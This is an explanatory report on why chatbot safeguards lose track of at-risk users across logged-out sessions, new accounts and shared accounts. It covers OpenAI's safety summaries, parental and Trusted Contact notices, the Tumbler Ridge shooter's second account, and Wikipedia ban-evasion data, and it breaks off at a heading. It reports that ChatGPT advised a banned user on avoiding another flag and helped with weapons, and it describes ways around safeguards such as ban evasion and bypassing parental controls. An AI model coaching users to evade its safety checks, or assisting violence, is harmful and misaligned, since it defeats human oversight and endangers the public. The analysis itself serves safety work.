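# Logged-out use, new accounts and provider switching as limits on detecting risk over time in chatbots

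## How a chatbot can notice risk that builds up over many conversations

Most people bring everyday questions to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but some write about despair, self-harm or violence, and the companies that run chatbots have built safeguards to look for signs of danger in what users write. The simplest safeguards assess one message or one conversation at a time. Longitudinal risk detection means recognizing danger from signs spread over several conversations, even when none is alarming on its own.

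A chatbot can notice risk that builds up over many conversations only while the provider can tell that they come from the same person. The provider loses that link when someone uses the chatbot without logging in, opens a new account, or moves to another company's chatbot. How much of this risk can be detected depends partly on how often people do these things and how often the provider can restore the link.

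A hypothetical example shows why connecting conversations matters. A man asks a chatbot how to transfer his dog's registration to his sister. Ten days later he asks how to write a simple will, and a week after that he asks how to schedule emails for a future date. Each question is ordinary on its own, but taken together they could mean that he is giving away what he loves, settling his affairs and preparing farewells, which are all warning signs of suicide, or that he is about to have heart surgery.

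Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 users is at serious risk, that each of the three questions is five times as common among those users as among everyone else, and that the questions occur independently of one another within each group. One question raises the estimated chance that this man is at risk from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and all three raise it to about 11%. If the provider can't connect one of the three conversations to the others, the estimate is only about 2.4%. Even with all three, he is probably not at serious risk, which is a reason to start with a more careful reply rather than a call to the police.

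### Memory, logs and safety context

A language model by itself retains no information between conversations. An earlier conversation can affect a later one only if the provider's software retrieves stored information and adds it to the text the model receives. ChatGPT has three kinds of stored material that are easy to confuse.

Memory is the stored information that users can see. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot uses past chats, saved details, files and connected apps to personalise its answers, and that users can correct or delete what it remembers. Memory is meant for convenience and does not retain every detail.

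Logs are the conversations stored on the company's systems. The company can keep a log for years without the model ever receiving any of it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats are stored until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already disconnected them from the account or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

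Safety context is the small amount of earlier material that the model receives because it is relevant to a serious danger. The model receives it mainly through safety summaries, which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced. These are short, factual notes on earlier safety-relevant conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory.

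There is a good reason not to rely on ordinary chatbot memory to notice risk that builds up over many conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from May 2026, warns that memory built for personalisation can reinforce a user's delusions from one conversation to the next and still miss a pattern of escalating risk. The primer also describes a problem with the alternative: people who disclose suicidal thoughts expect privacy, but preventing suicide often requires someone to pass information on.

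Users may not be able to see the difference between memory and safety context. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, describes a test of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Using an account registered to a 13-year-old, a tester described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it was all a joke and asked the chatbot to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory. By OpenAI's description, that reply refers to the memory a user can edit, so the teenager or a parent could not tell from it whether a log or safety summary remained.

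### From a flag to a reply, a ban or a notice

OpenAI described its system in two posts in spring 2026. The April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), covers monitoring and enforcement, and the May post covers what the model does when it has earlier context.

Automated systems first examine what users write and how they behave. They use classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When these systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it. OpenAI lets them see the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time, because an automated flag may not capture what the user meant. The reviewers can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.

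Safety summaries influence how ChatGPT replies. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT receives one in a later conversation only when it is relevant to a serious concern. ChatGPT may then calm the situation, withhold details it would otherwise give, or steer the user towards help. At launch, OpenAI limited the system to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health professionals helped the company decide when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long the model should take it into account, though OpenAI has not published that period. OpenAI does not say in either post whether human reviewers also see the summaries.

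The possible responses differ in how closely they depend on an account.

| Response | What prompts it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious reply | Earlier context changes the meaning of a new request | A connection between the new conversation and the earlier one |
| Temporary suspension | Serious concern about violence | The account |
| Ban | A serious breach of the usage policies | The account, and any others OpenAI ties to the same user |
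| Notice to a parent | Serious concern about a teenager's safety, or account action over violence | A teenager's account linked to a parent's |
| Notice to a Trusted Contact | Serious concern about an adult's suicide risk | A personal account on which the user has named a contact |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to other people | Enough information to identify the person |

The simplest way to detect risk over time is to count a user's worrying conversations. In late October 2026 the Romanian news agency Mediafax, drawing on Reuters, reported in *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT* that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might suspend an account after several of them. The rollout was reported to begin within the following weeks. This kind of count only works if the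 conversations take place on the same account. If OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal.

OpenAI notifies parents of a concern only if their account is linked to the teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before a notice goes out, while cases of violence may be reviewed differently. The notice gives the type of concern but does not include the conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI extended these notices to linked accounts that it had deactivated for violent threats or acts (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). The notices stop if either the parent or the teenager unlinks the accounts, and the parent is told if the teenager does so.

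Common Sense Media tested what triggers a parental notice. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges, but none triggered a notice. The organisation's wider testing produced four notices, all from accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. One of those accounts had received 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists judged to warrant crisis resources. It produced two notices, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. Common Sense Media concluded that the notices seem to depend on accumulated history, not on how serious any one disclosure is.

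If that is right, a teenager who opens a new account loses whatever protection the old one had built up. The evidence is suggestive but thin. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notices can go out, and some, but not all, of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that. The testers had also sent many more alarming messages from the older accounts. The wider testing produced about one notice for every 200 prompts that warranted crisis resources. If each such prompt has a small chance of triggering a notice, a dozen short conversations could well produce none, even if account history plays no role. A fairer test would send the same number of alarming messages from old and new accounts.

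Adults can opt in to a similar feature, Trusted Contact, which launched in May 2026. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated systems then detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers assess the case, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for this review. The feature is available only on personal accounts, with one contact per account, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, so it does not cover an account that the same person uses in a company or university workspace.

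OpenAI reserves police referrals for cases of danger to other people. Reviewers assess these cases against structured criteria, which OpenAI keeps flexible because a user planning violence may never spell out the target, means and timing. In August 2025, OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, put referrals at roughly 15 to 30 a year and described staff who wanted more, including in the case of the suspect in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. For nearly everyone whose conversations show a worrying pattern, the chatbot's own reply or a notice to someone close to them therefore matters more than a police referral.

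All of this describes OpenAI. We did not check whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or Character.AI carry safety context from one conversation to the next. In November 2025, Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI all had serious gaps as mental health support for teenagers, including missed warning signs. That finding predates safety summaries and doesn't show what any of the four companies stores.

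### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested the new system on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, OpenAI reported improvements of 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

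These figures are hard to interpret because the company published no starting point. An improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 50% safe responses to 76%, or from 20% to about 30%. If it means percentage points, it could be a rise from 40% to 92%. A system at 76% or 92% would be useful, but one at 30% would still fail more than two times in three. The larger gain for harm to others also doesn't show that the model handles violence better than suicide, because its responses about violence may have started from a lower point.

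OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a summary can identify the right subject and still get a fact wrong, and that error then carries over into later conversations. The averages also don't show how many summaries were badly wrong. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies written with the summaries and replies written without them. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse, but it doesn't measure how many safe users the system treats as dangerous.

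The main limit of the tests is that they measure how much earlier context helps when the model has it, but not how often the model has it in real use. If the provider can connect the relevant conversations for only seven in ten people at risk, a safety summary can't help the other three. OpenAI has not published the actual share. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. That report would be a natural place for the figure.

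### Privacy settings and identity resets

According to OpenAI, switching memory off does not switch off the safety context. The company treats the limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations as separate from personalisation.

Temporary chats in ChatGPT do not appear in the user's history or create memories. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations in its replies when safety requires it. OpenAI does not state whether a temporary chat can lead to a new safety summary.

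So, according to the company, account settings do not cut a person's conversations off from earlier safety context. But the summaries expire, and if a danger develops slowly enough, the notes on its early stages may be gone while it is still developing. Otherwise, the context is lost mainly when a person's conversations are no longer under the same account.

An identity reset is any event after which the provider no longer connects a person's new conversations with their earlier ones. Logged-out use, a new account and a move to another provider can each cause one. A reset is incidental if the person makes it for convenience, privacy or cost, with no wish to escape detection. For example, someone might ask a question on a borrowed computer without signing in, or switch to a cheaper chatbot. People make deliberate resets to escape a ban, a warning or an alert.

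After either a deliberate or an incidental reset, the provider cannot link the new conversation to earlier ones. People reset deliberately only if they know or suspect that the provider has noticed something. An incidental reset can happen to anyone, including a person in despair who has never heard of safety summaries and would not object to one.

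## Using a chatbot without logging in

A logged-out session is a conversation with a chatbot in which the user has not signed in to an account. The provider still receives the text and can respond to it, but has no account linking the conversation to the person's earlier ones. Someone with an account may use a logged-out session because they are on a borrowed computer or don't want a question to appear in their history. Someone who has never opened an account has only logged-out sessions, and each new one may be an identity reset.

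A temporary chat differs from logged-out use because the user is still logged in, so OpenAI can draw on earlier safety context. A deleted chat also took place under an account, and OpenAI may have flagged it or written a safety summary before the user deleted it. When a family shares one account, the provider has the opposite problem because it connects different people's conversations.

### ChatGPT's logged-out mode

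On 1 April 2024, OpenAI began to let people use ChatGPT without an account. Before then, users of the free version had to give OpenAI an email address and a phone number, according to Tech.co's *You Can Now Use ChatGPT Without Logging In*.

At first, logged-out users had access only to GPT-3.5, the model that then powered the free version. OpenAI also applied stricter content rules to them, "blocking prompts and generations in a wider range of categories". The software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI*, a short post on the launch, that the company did not explain what this meant. It is unclear whether the stricter rules still apply, because OpenAI's current help page on logged-out use doesn't mention them.

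That page, OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, set out the following rules in November 2026. A logged-out user can have one conversation at a time, available only during the current session in the same browser. Once they start a new chat, they can't go back to the old one. If they choose to log in or create an account, they can keep their latest conversation but none of the earlier ones, so logging in can repair only part of the break in their history.

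A conversation that the user can no longer see may still be in OpenAI's logs. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, had access to messages from logged-out users from March 2025 onwards. OpenAI therefore stores at least some of these messages, but it is difficult to work out which of them came from the same person.

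The browser provides only a weak link between a logged-out user's sessions. It saves the setting that controls whether OpenAI may train its models on the user's chats, so users need to check that setting again when they change device. According to OpenAI's European privacy policy, cookies, which are small files that a website stores in the browser, also help to keep a logged-out user's preferences between sessions. OpenAI can therefore sometimes recognise a returning browser, but this doesn't reliably identify a person, because dozens of people may use the same browser on a library computer and one person may use a phone at night and a laptop during the day.

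In July 2026, OpenAI did not yet offer logged-out use in Europe outside the UK, and it trained its models on logged-out chats by default. By November, it had extended access to the rest of Europe, and the training default depended on the user's location and settings. OpenAI may still ask some people to log in before their first message, depending on their location or network.

Other companies' rules varied when ChatGPT made this change. In April 2024, Tech.co reported that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini required an account, that Microsoft's Bing Chat did not, and that xAI's Grok required a paid subscription to the social network X. That report is too old to show which chatbots people can use without an account in late 2026, and ChatGPT's own rules changed substantially in four months of that year.

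### Which protections still work

Protections that need only the text of the current conversation can work in a logged-out session, but those that restrict a user's access or notify someone else generally need an account.

| Protection | In a logged-out session |
|---|---|
| The model's judgement of the current conversation | Can work |
| Content filters | Can work |
| Crisis resources and on-screen warnings | Can work, though some warnings vary by country |
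| Safety summaries of earlier conversations | OpenAI does not say |
| Suspension or ban of an account | Needs an account |
| Emailed warning with an appeal link | Needs an account |
| Notice to a parent or Trusted Contact | Needs an account set up for it in advance |
| Age prediction | OpenAI describes it as a judgement about an account |

For a person in distress, the most important protections may be those that work without an account. OpenAI has described two measures in ChatGPT that don't depend on knowing who the user is. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sends the sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to models chosen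 to handle them.

The model can also detect danger that builds up within a single conversation, and it improved at this in OpenAI's tests. A logged-out user who keeps writing in the same conversation could benefit from that improvement, provided OpenAI gives them a model with the same training. When they start a new chat, the model no longer has access to the earlier messages.

Stricter content rules can't fully make up for this. A filter that examines each question separately could catch the man in the earlier example only by blocking ordinary questions about wills, which would inconvenience a very large number of people who are in no danger. Stricter filters are more useful for requests that are dangerous on their own.

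Safety summaries are the protection designed for a case like his, but OpenAI has not made clear whether they cover logged-out use. In its May 2026 post on the summaries and its help page on logged-out use, the company does not address whether a logged-out conversation can lead to a new summary, or whether ChatGPT can receive an existing one when the user is logged out.

OpenAI could in principle attach a summary to a browser, as it already does with the training setting. That would help someone who always uses their own laptop, but on a shared computer, a note about one person's suicidal thoughts could affect the replies a stranger receives. Until OpenAI says whether it does this, the cautious assumption is that a logged-out session neither adds to the safety context nor draws on it.

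### The November 2026 warnings

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced warnings about child sexual abuse material as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. The warnings show that a company can do something about logged-out users, but that its options are limited.

When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it ends the conversation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), it also warns the user that sexualising children causes harm even when the material is artificial, and offers specialist support to help them stop. If the user is logged in, OpenAI also hides the chat from their history and may suspend their account. Repeated violations can lead to a longer suspension, permanent closure or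 a report to the police.

Reports differ on the length of the first suspension. Infobae gives it as 24 hours, as does Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Business Today, citing OpenAI's help page, reports that the company suspends accounts only in some cases and has not specified a standard 24-hour period. In September 2025, OpenAI said its policy was to ban the associated accounts immediately and report every instance, including requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Under the new measures, OpenAI appears to issue a warning and a temporary suspension before a permanent ban in at least some cases.

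Infobae and Business Today report that logged-out users may also see the warnings. OpenAI can end their conversation and direct them to support, but it has no account to suspend and can't send the email that tells account holders why they lost access and how to appeal. OpenAI also has a harder time applying tougher penalties for repeat violations, because it must first know that the same person committed the earlier ones.

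Users with accounts won't always see the warnings, which don't yet apply to business, university or healthcare workspaces, or to voice mode, the desktop apps or OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A logged-out visitor to the ChatGPT website may therefore see a warning that a student logged in to a university workspace would not.

Some evidence suggests that an on-screen referral can lead people to seek help. According to Infobae, Frances Frost of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, said that its Stop It Now helpline often receives calls from people referred by an AI chatbot. This does not show what share of people act on such referrals.

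The warnings are also easy to show to logged-out users, because one request is enough to trigger them. A user whose risk builds up over weeks may never make such a request.

### How many people use ChatGPT logged out

OpenAI's 2025 usage study gives only a rough idea of how many people use ChatGPT without logging in. Chatterji and colleagues described logged-out users as "a minority share" of ChatGPT users between May 2024 and mid-2025, but gave no percentage. They reported more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025. That total appears to include logged-out users, who could number 10 million or 300 million. Their share may have grown since then, because OpenAI has opened logged-out use to more of Europe.

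Even a precise count of logged-out users would not equal the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week without logging in appears as two users.

The study's findings about what people discuss with ChatGPT don't cover logged-out sessions. The researchers classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. They excluded logged-out users because the dataset had no messages from them before March 2025, and including them only from that point would have made the sample inconsistent. They also excluded deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18. They found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but this doesn't show how often people raise those subjects when logged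 out.

Tech.co suggested that OpenAI's 2024 decision to let people use ChatGPT without an account would appeal to those who didn't want to give the company personal information. Someone with a painful or embarrassing question might feel the same way. But a person who confides in a chatbot every night may want it to remember what they said, and so log in.

Longitudinal risk detection also depends on how logged-out use is spread among people at risk. Suppose that 10% of their conversations are logged out, and that a danger becomes clear only when the provider can connect three conversations. If one person in ten never logs in and the others always do, the provider misses the full pattern for 10% of people at risk. If everyone instead has a 10% chance of being logged out each time, the provider misses at least one of the three conversations for about 27%. The share of users who are logged out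 would not distinguish between these two situations.

### Several people on one account

When several people share an account, the provider may attribute all their conversations to one person. Suppose the three questions in the earlier example came from a family, with the mother asking about the dog's registration, the father about a will, and their daughter about scheduling emails. Under the same assumptions, a system that treats them as one person would estimate an 11% chance that this person is at serious risk. The correct figure for each family member is about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of them is at risk is about 1.5%.

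The mistake could also affect the replies they receive. If the daughter has written about self-harm and her father later asks about a painkiller dose, ChatGPT might receive a safety summary of her conversation and withhold information he needs. Conversely, if her father often asks about medicines for his job as a nurse, the system might mistake a worrying question from her for another of his.

OpenAI warns on its help page about account closures that sharing an account in ways that break its terms can lead to closure, and notes in its guidance on suspicious activity that sharing can trigger a security alert. These measures can protect an account from misuse, but OpenAI can't use them to tell which member of a family wrote a particular message.

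## Opening a new account

A new account starts with no chat history, no safety summaries and no record of past violations, unless the provider works out that it belongs to an existing user.

People open second accounts for different reasons. Someone may want to keep work and home separate, a teenager may want to avoid parental controls, and a banned user may want to keep using the chatbot. The reason affects how dangerous the gap in detection is and how hard the provider should try to close it.

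### Work, home and forgotten passwords

Most reasons for having two accounts are probably ordinary. An employer or university may supply an account to someone who already has a personal one. Another person may lose access to an old email address and start again, and a third may keep a separate account for a side business. These people aren't hiding anything, but a second account can still split a pattern of warning signs across both accounts.

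How much the provider misses depends on how evenly a person divides their use between accounts. Suppose the man who asked about his dog, his will and scheduled emails picks one of two accounts at random for each question. If he has a 90% chance of picking his home account each time, all three questions end up in the same account about 73% of the time. If he is equally likely to pick either account, the figure is 25%. Someone who permanently replaces an old account loses their earlier history once, and the new account can then build up its own.

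Joining the accounts also has a drawback, because a person who confided in ChatGPT at home might be appalled if that conversation changed the replies they got at work. There is a reasonable case for leaving accounts separate for users with no record of dangerous behaviour, even though the provider will then miss some people at risk.

### Teenagers and parental controls

When OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its guardrails are "not foolproof" and that people can bypass them if they intend to.

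Parents are notified if a teenager unlinks the accounts, but they are less likely to notice if the teenager keeps the link and opens another account. The Consumer Reports guide *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* listed new accounts and logged-out use among the ways around the controls. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on the feature, told Consumer Reports that "savvy teens can easily bypass parental controls". OpenAI's current help page doesn't list a notification for a second account. Parents also can't see a teenager's activity on the linked account, so they may not realise that the teenager has stopped using it.

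A teenager whose parent has set quiet hours from ten o'clock may open another account just to finish an essay, without thinking about safety alerts. The reset is still incidental, but the parent won't get a notice if conversations on the new account later turn to self-harm.

The new account may still have some protection. At the time of the Consumer Reports guide, ChatGPT relied on the birthdate a new user entered. OpenAI now also predicts users' ages and can apply its teen protections to an account it judges to be a minor's, but age prediction doesn't identify a parent to notify.

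In October 2026, a parent in Hawaii sued OpenAI, alleging that children can open accounts without the company ever checking for parental consent. According to El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18*, the complaint says that ChatGPT kept responding to a 12-year-old after she gave her age. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the lawsuit when El Cronista reported it.

Neither Consumer Reports nor Torney said how many teenagers get round the controls. Torney's "easily" refers only to how little effort it takes. Common Sense Media's tests with new accounts suggest what a teenager might lose by starting again, but they don't show how many do. The most useful figure would be the share of teenagers in distress who get round the controls. It could be higher than the share among teenagers in general, because some would badly want privacy, or lower, because others may half hope that a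 parent finds out.

Consumer Reports also relayed Common Sense Media's suggestion that parents leave ChatGPT's memory on, partly because it may help the chatbot detect distress across several conversations. A second account undermines both that benefit and the safety summaries OpenAI has since introduced.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

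O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI shut the account down in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

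OpenAI had a system for identifying people who try to return after a ban, including bans for violent activities, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account or what it contained, but later reports give some of these details. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes a US court ruling that describes it as an account she "created after" OpenAI removed the first one. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reported that she began using the account soon after the ban and continued until the day of the attack. The magazine's reporter reviewed material from Van Rootselaar's chat history and interviewed anonymous sources familiar with it.

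According to that investigation, violence came up repeatedly on the second account, where Van Rootselaar discussed firearms and explosives, had ChatGPT write stories about mass killings, and uploaded photos of harm to herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), a later article by the same reporter, describes conversations between September and December 2025 about weapon parts that Van Rootselaar was making or planning to make. If these reports are right, OpenAI could have recognised the danger from the second account without linking it to the first.

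Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar used her second account to tell ChatGPT that OpenAI had banned her over a scenario in which she attacked a real shopping mall, though she claimed that it hadn't been real. ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag. A classifier that looked for users describing an earlier ban for violence might have detected this from a single conversation. That would have given reviewers a reason to look at the account, although many people who mention a ban will only be complaining or joking.

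Facts that are still not public include the exact date she opened the account, whether OpenAI's automated systems ever flagged it, and why the system for repeat violators missed it. O'Leary's letter leaves open the possibility that the systems flagged the second account but nobody connected it with the first. OpenAI did not respond to Mother Jones' questions.

CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge noted in the ruling that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor. OpenAI could not have notified a parent through parental controls in June 2025, because it launched them three months later. Even under the current rules, a parent would have needed a link to each of her accounts to get notices about both.

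### The referral threshold and the missed account

OpenAI made one mistake before the ban and another after it, and they need different remedies. In June 2025, it had found the account, and staff had considered telling the police. Better linking of accounts would not have changed that decision because, if the court's description is right, the second account did not yet exist. After the ban, OpenAI lost track of her. A lower threshold for police referrals could not by itself have led it to an account it didn't know was hers.

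Public criticism has often focused on OpenAI's decision not to call the police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community. The part of the apology quoted by Michigan Public (2026) addresses the failure to alert the police to the account banned in June, but doesn't mention the second account. The victims' families have raised both, and argue in their lawsuit that OpenAI also failed to act when the banned user created another account.

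The two failures may also have compounded each other. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria, and had since made them more flexible. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today. She did not say when the criteria changed. Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. If the new criteria were in force by then, finding her second account could have led reviewers to reopen the first case under rules that called for a referral. If they took effect only weeks before the attack, OpenAI had much less time to act.

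The case also shows a weakness of bans as a safety measure. OpenAI could monitor the first account, but it gave that up when it closed the account without telling anyone outside the company. When a banned user returns unnoticed, the provider knows less about them than it did before the ban. This doesn't mean OpenAI should have kept serving someone who wrote about mass shootings, but a ban may do little more than make the user open a new account if the provider makes no referral and can't reliably recognise them when they return.

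### Would finding the second account have prevented the attack?

OpenAI had several possible chances to intervene, and each would have left something else to go right.

| What OpenAI could have done | What the police would have learned | What would still have had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the first account in June 2025 | She had described scenarios involving gun violence | The police intervene, and the effect lasts for eight months |
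| Block the second account at once | Nothing new | She doesn't get similar help elsewhere |
| Connect the second account to the ban in autumn 2025 | The contents of both accounts, including conversations about weapons | OpenAI refers the case, and the police act in time |
| Flag the second account on its content alone | The contents of the second account | OpenAI refers the case, and the police act in time |

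CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the attack and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. This history could support either side of the argument. Officers who knew it might have taken a report about weapons very seriously, but their earlier contacts with her had not prevented the attack.

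She may also have had help from someone else. In October 2026, the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant of Washington state for conspiracy to commit murder. According to Mother Jones, the criminal complaint alleges that Bryant gave Van Rootselaar advice and money during the six months before the shooting, and that they talked daily on the messaging platform Discord. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, a second ban from ChatGPT would not have cut off his help, but a police investigation might have uncovered the messages.

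Suppose, for illustration, that better linking had given OpenAI a 70% chance of finding the account in time, that OpenAI would then have had an 80% chance of referring the case, and that the police would then have had a 50% chance of stopping the attack. The overall chance of preventing it would be 28%, which would be well worth having with eight lives at stake. The real probabilities are unknown, but the evidence supports the view that finding the account would have given OpenAI another opportunity to call the police, probably with more to tell them than in June.

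### Developments up to December 2026

In her letter, O'Leary committed OpenAI to improving its detection of banned users who return, prioritizing the most dangerous. She also promised that the company would periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use, work further with the Canadian government on referral criteria, give Canadian police a direct contact, and offer more local support to users in distress. By April, a spokesperson had told Global News that OpenAI had improved its detection of repeat violators. The statement contained no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many returning users the system caught before or after the change. OpenAI could include those figures in the Community Safety Report it plans for early 2027.

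The lawsuits began in March, when the mother of a wounded 12-year-old sued OpenAI in British Columbia (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, 2026). Families of victims later filed seven cases in California, and witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed the new cases on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued as well. OpenAI denies the plaintiffs' allegations.

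Canadian authorities, including the federal police, are also investigating. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over records about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

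CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that in November Niki Sharma, the province's departing attorney general, urged the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code.

The chat logs may soon resolve some of the open questions. On 3 December, the judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of practical guidance on making weapons. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiffs' complaints are due to be made public, largely unredacted, on 8 December, but the two sides must still agree on redactions to the full logs. The logs could show when Van Rootselaar began using the second account and how often she wrote about violence there. The public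 would also need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether its systems flagged any of those messages.

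## How often banned users return on social platforms, and how many are caught

OpenAI says it has improved its detection of banned users who return, but it has published no figures. The closest evidence comes from social platforms, where researchers can study public accounts. The relevant rates are the share of banned users who open another account and the share of those returning users whom the platform identifies. Both are hard to measure because a platform can't count the returning users it fails to recognise.

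Ban evasion means opening or using another account after a ban. It differs from sockpuppetry, in which one person runs several accounts at the same time, for example to make an unpopular opinion look widely shared. Someone who runs three accounts, has one banned and then opens a fourth has done both. Researchers call the banned account the parent and the later account the child.

### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

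The most detailed figures come from *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022). The researchers used Wikipedia because its moderators investigate suspected sockpuppets and record which accounts they have verified as belonging to the same person. On 10 March 2021, those records contained 19,395 groups of accounts. The researchers merged groups that had accounts in common, which left 18,707, each meant to contain all the known accounts of one person or organisation.

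A group doesn't show which account replaced which, so the researchers compared account opening dates with ban dates. Suppose someone runs accounts A and B at the same time, loses A to a ban on Monday and B to another on Wednesday, and opens C on Friday. B's ban was the last one before C opened, and C was the first account to open after B's ban, so B and C form a pair. Account A has no pair because C is already matched with B.

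This method produced 32,661 pairs. The researchers analysed only the first pair from each group, 8,551 in total, so that the most persistent evaders would not dominate the results. These figures imply an average of nearly four pairs per evader, though a few very persistent people may account for much of that.

Half of the child accounts opened within about 4 days and 20 hours of the parent's ban. The gaps had a standard deviation of 255 days, so some people came back only after months or years. The researchers also compared these accounts with banned accounts that had no known successor.

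| | Banned accounts with no known successor | Parent accounts | Child accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time active | 4 hours | 18 days | 3 days 12 hours |
| Median number of edits | 3 | 15 | 6 |

The typical child account lasted about a fifth as long as the typical parent account. Moderators may have been quicker to recognise someone they had dealt with before, but the child accounts also made more edits per day, which gave moderators more to notice. The child account outlasted its parent in 2,718 of the 8,551 pairs (31.8%). Niverthi and colleagues call these evasions successful, although moderators eventually caught all of them.

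### Three detection tests

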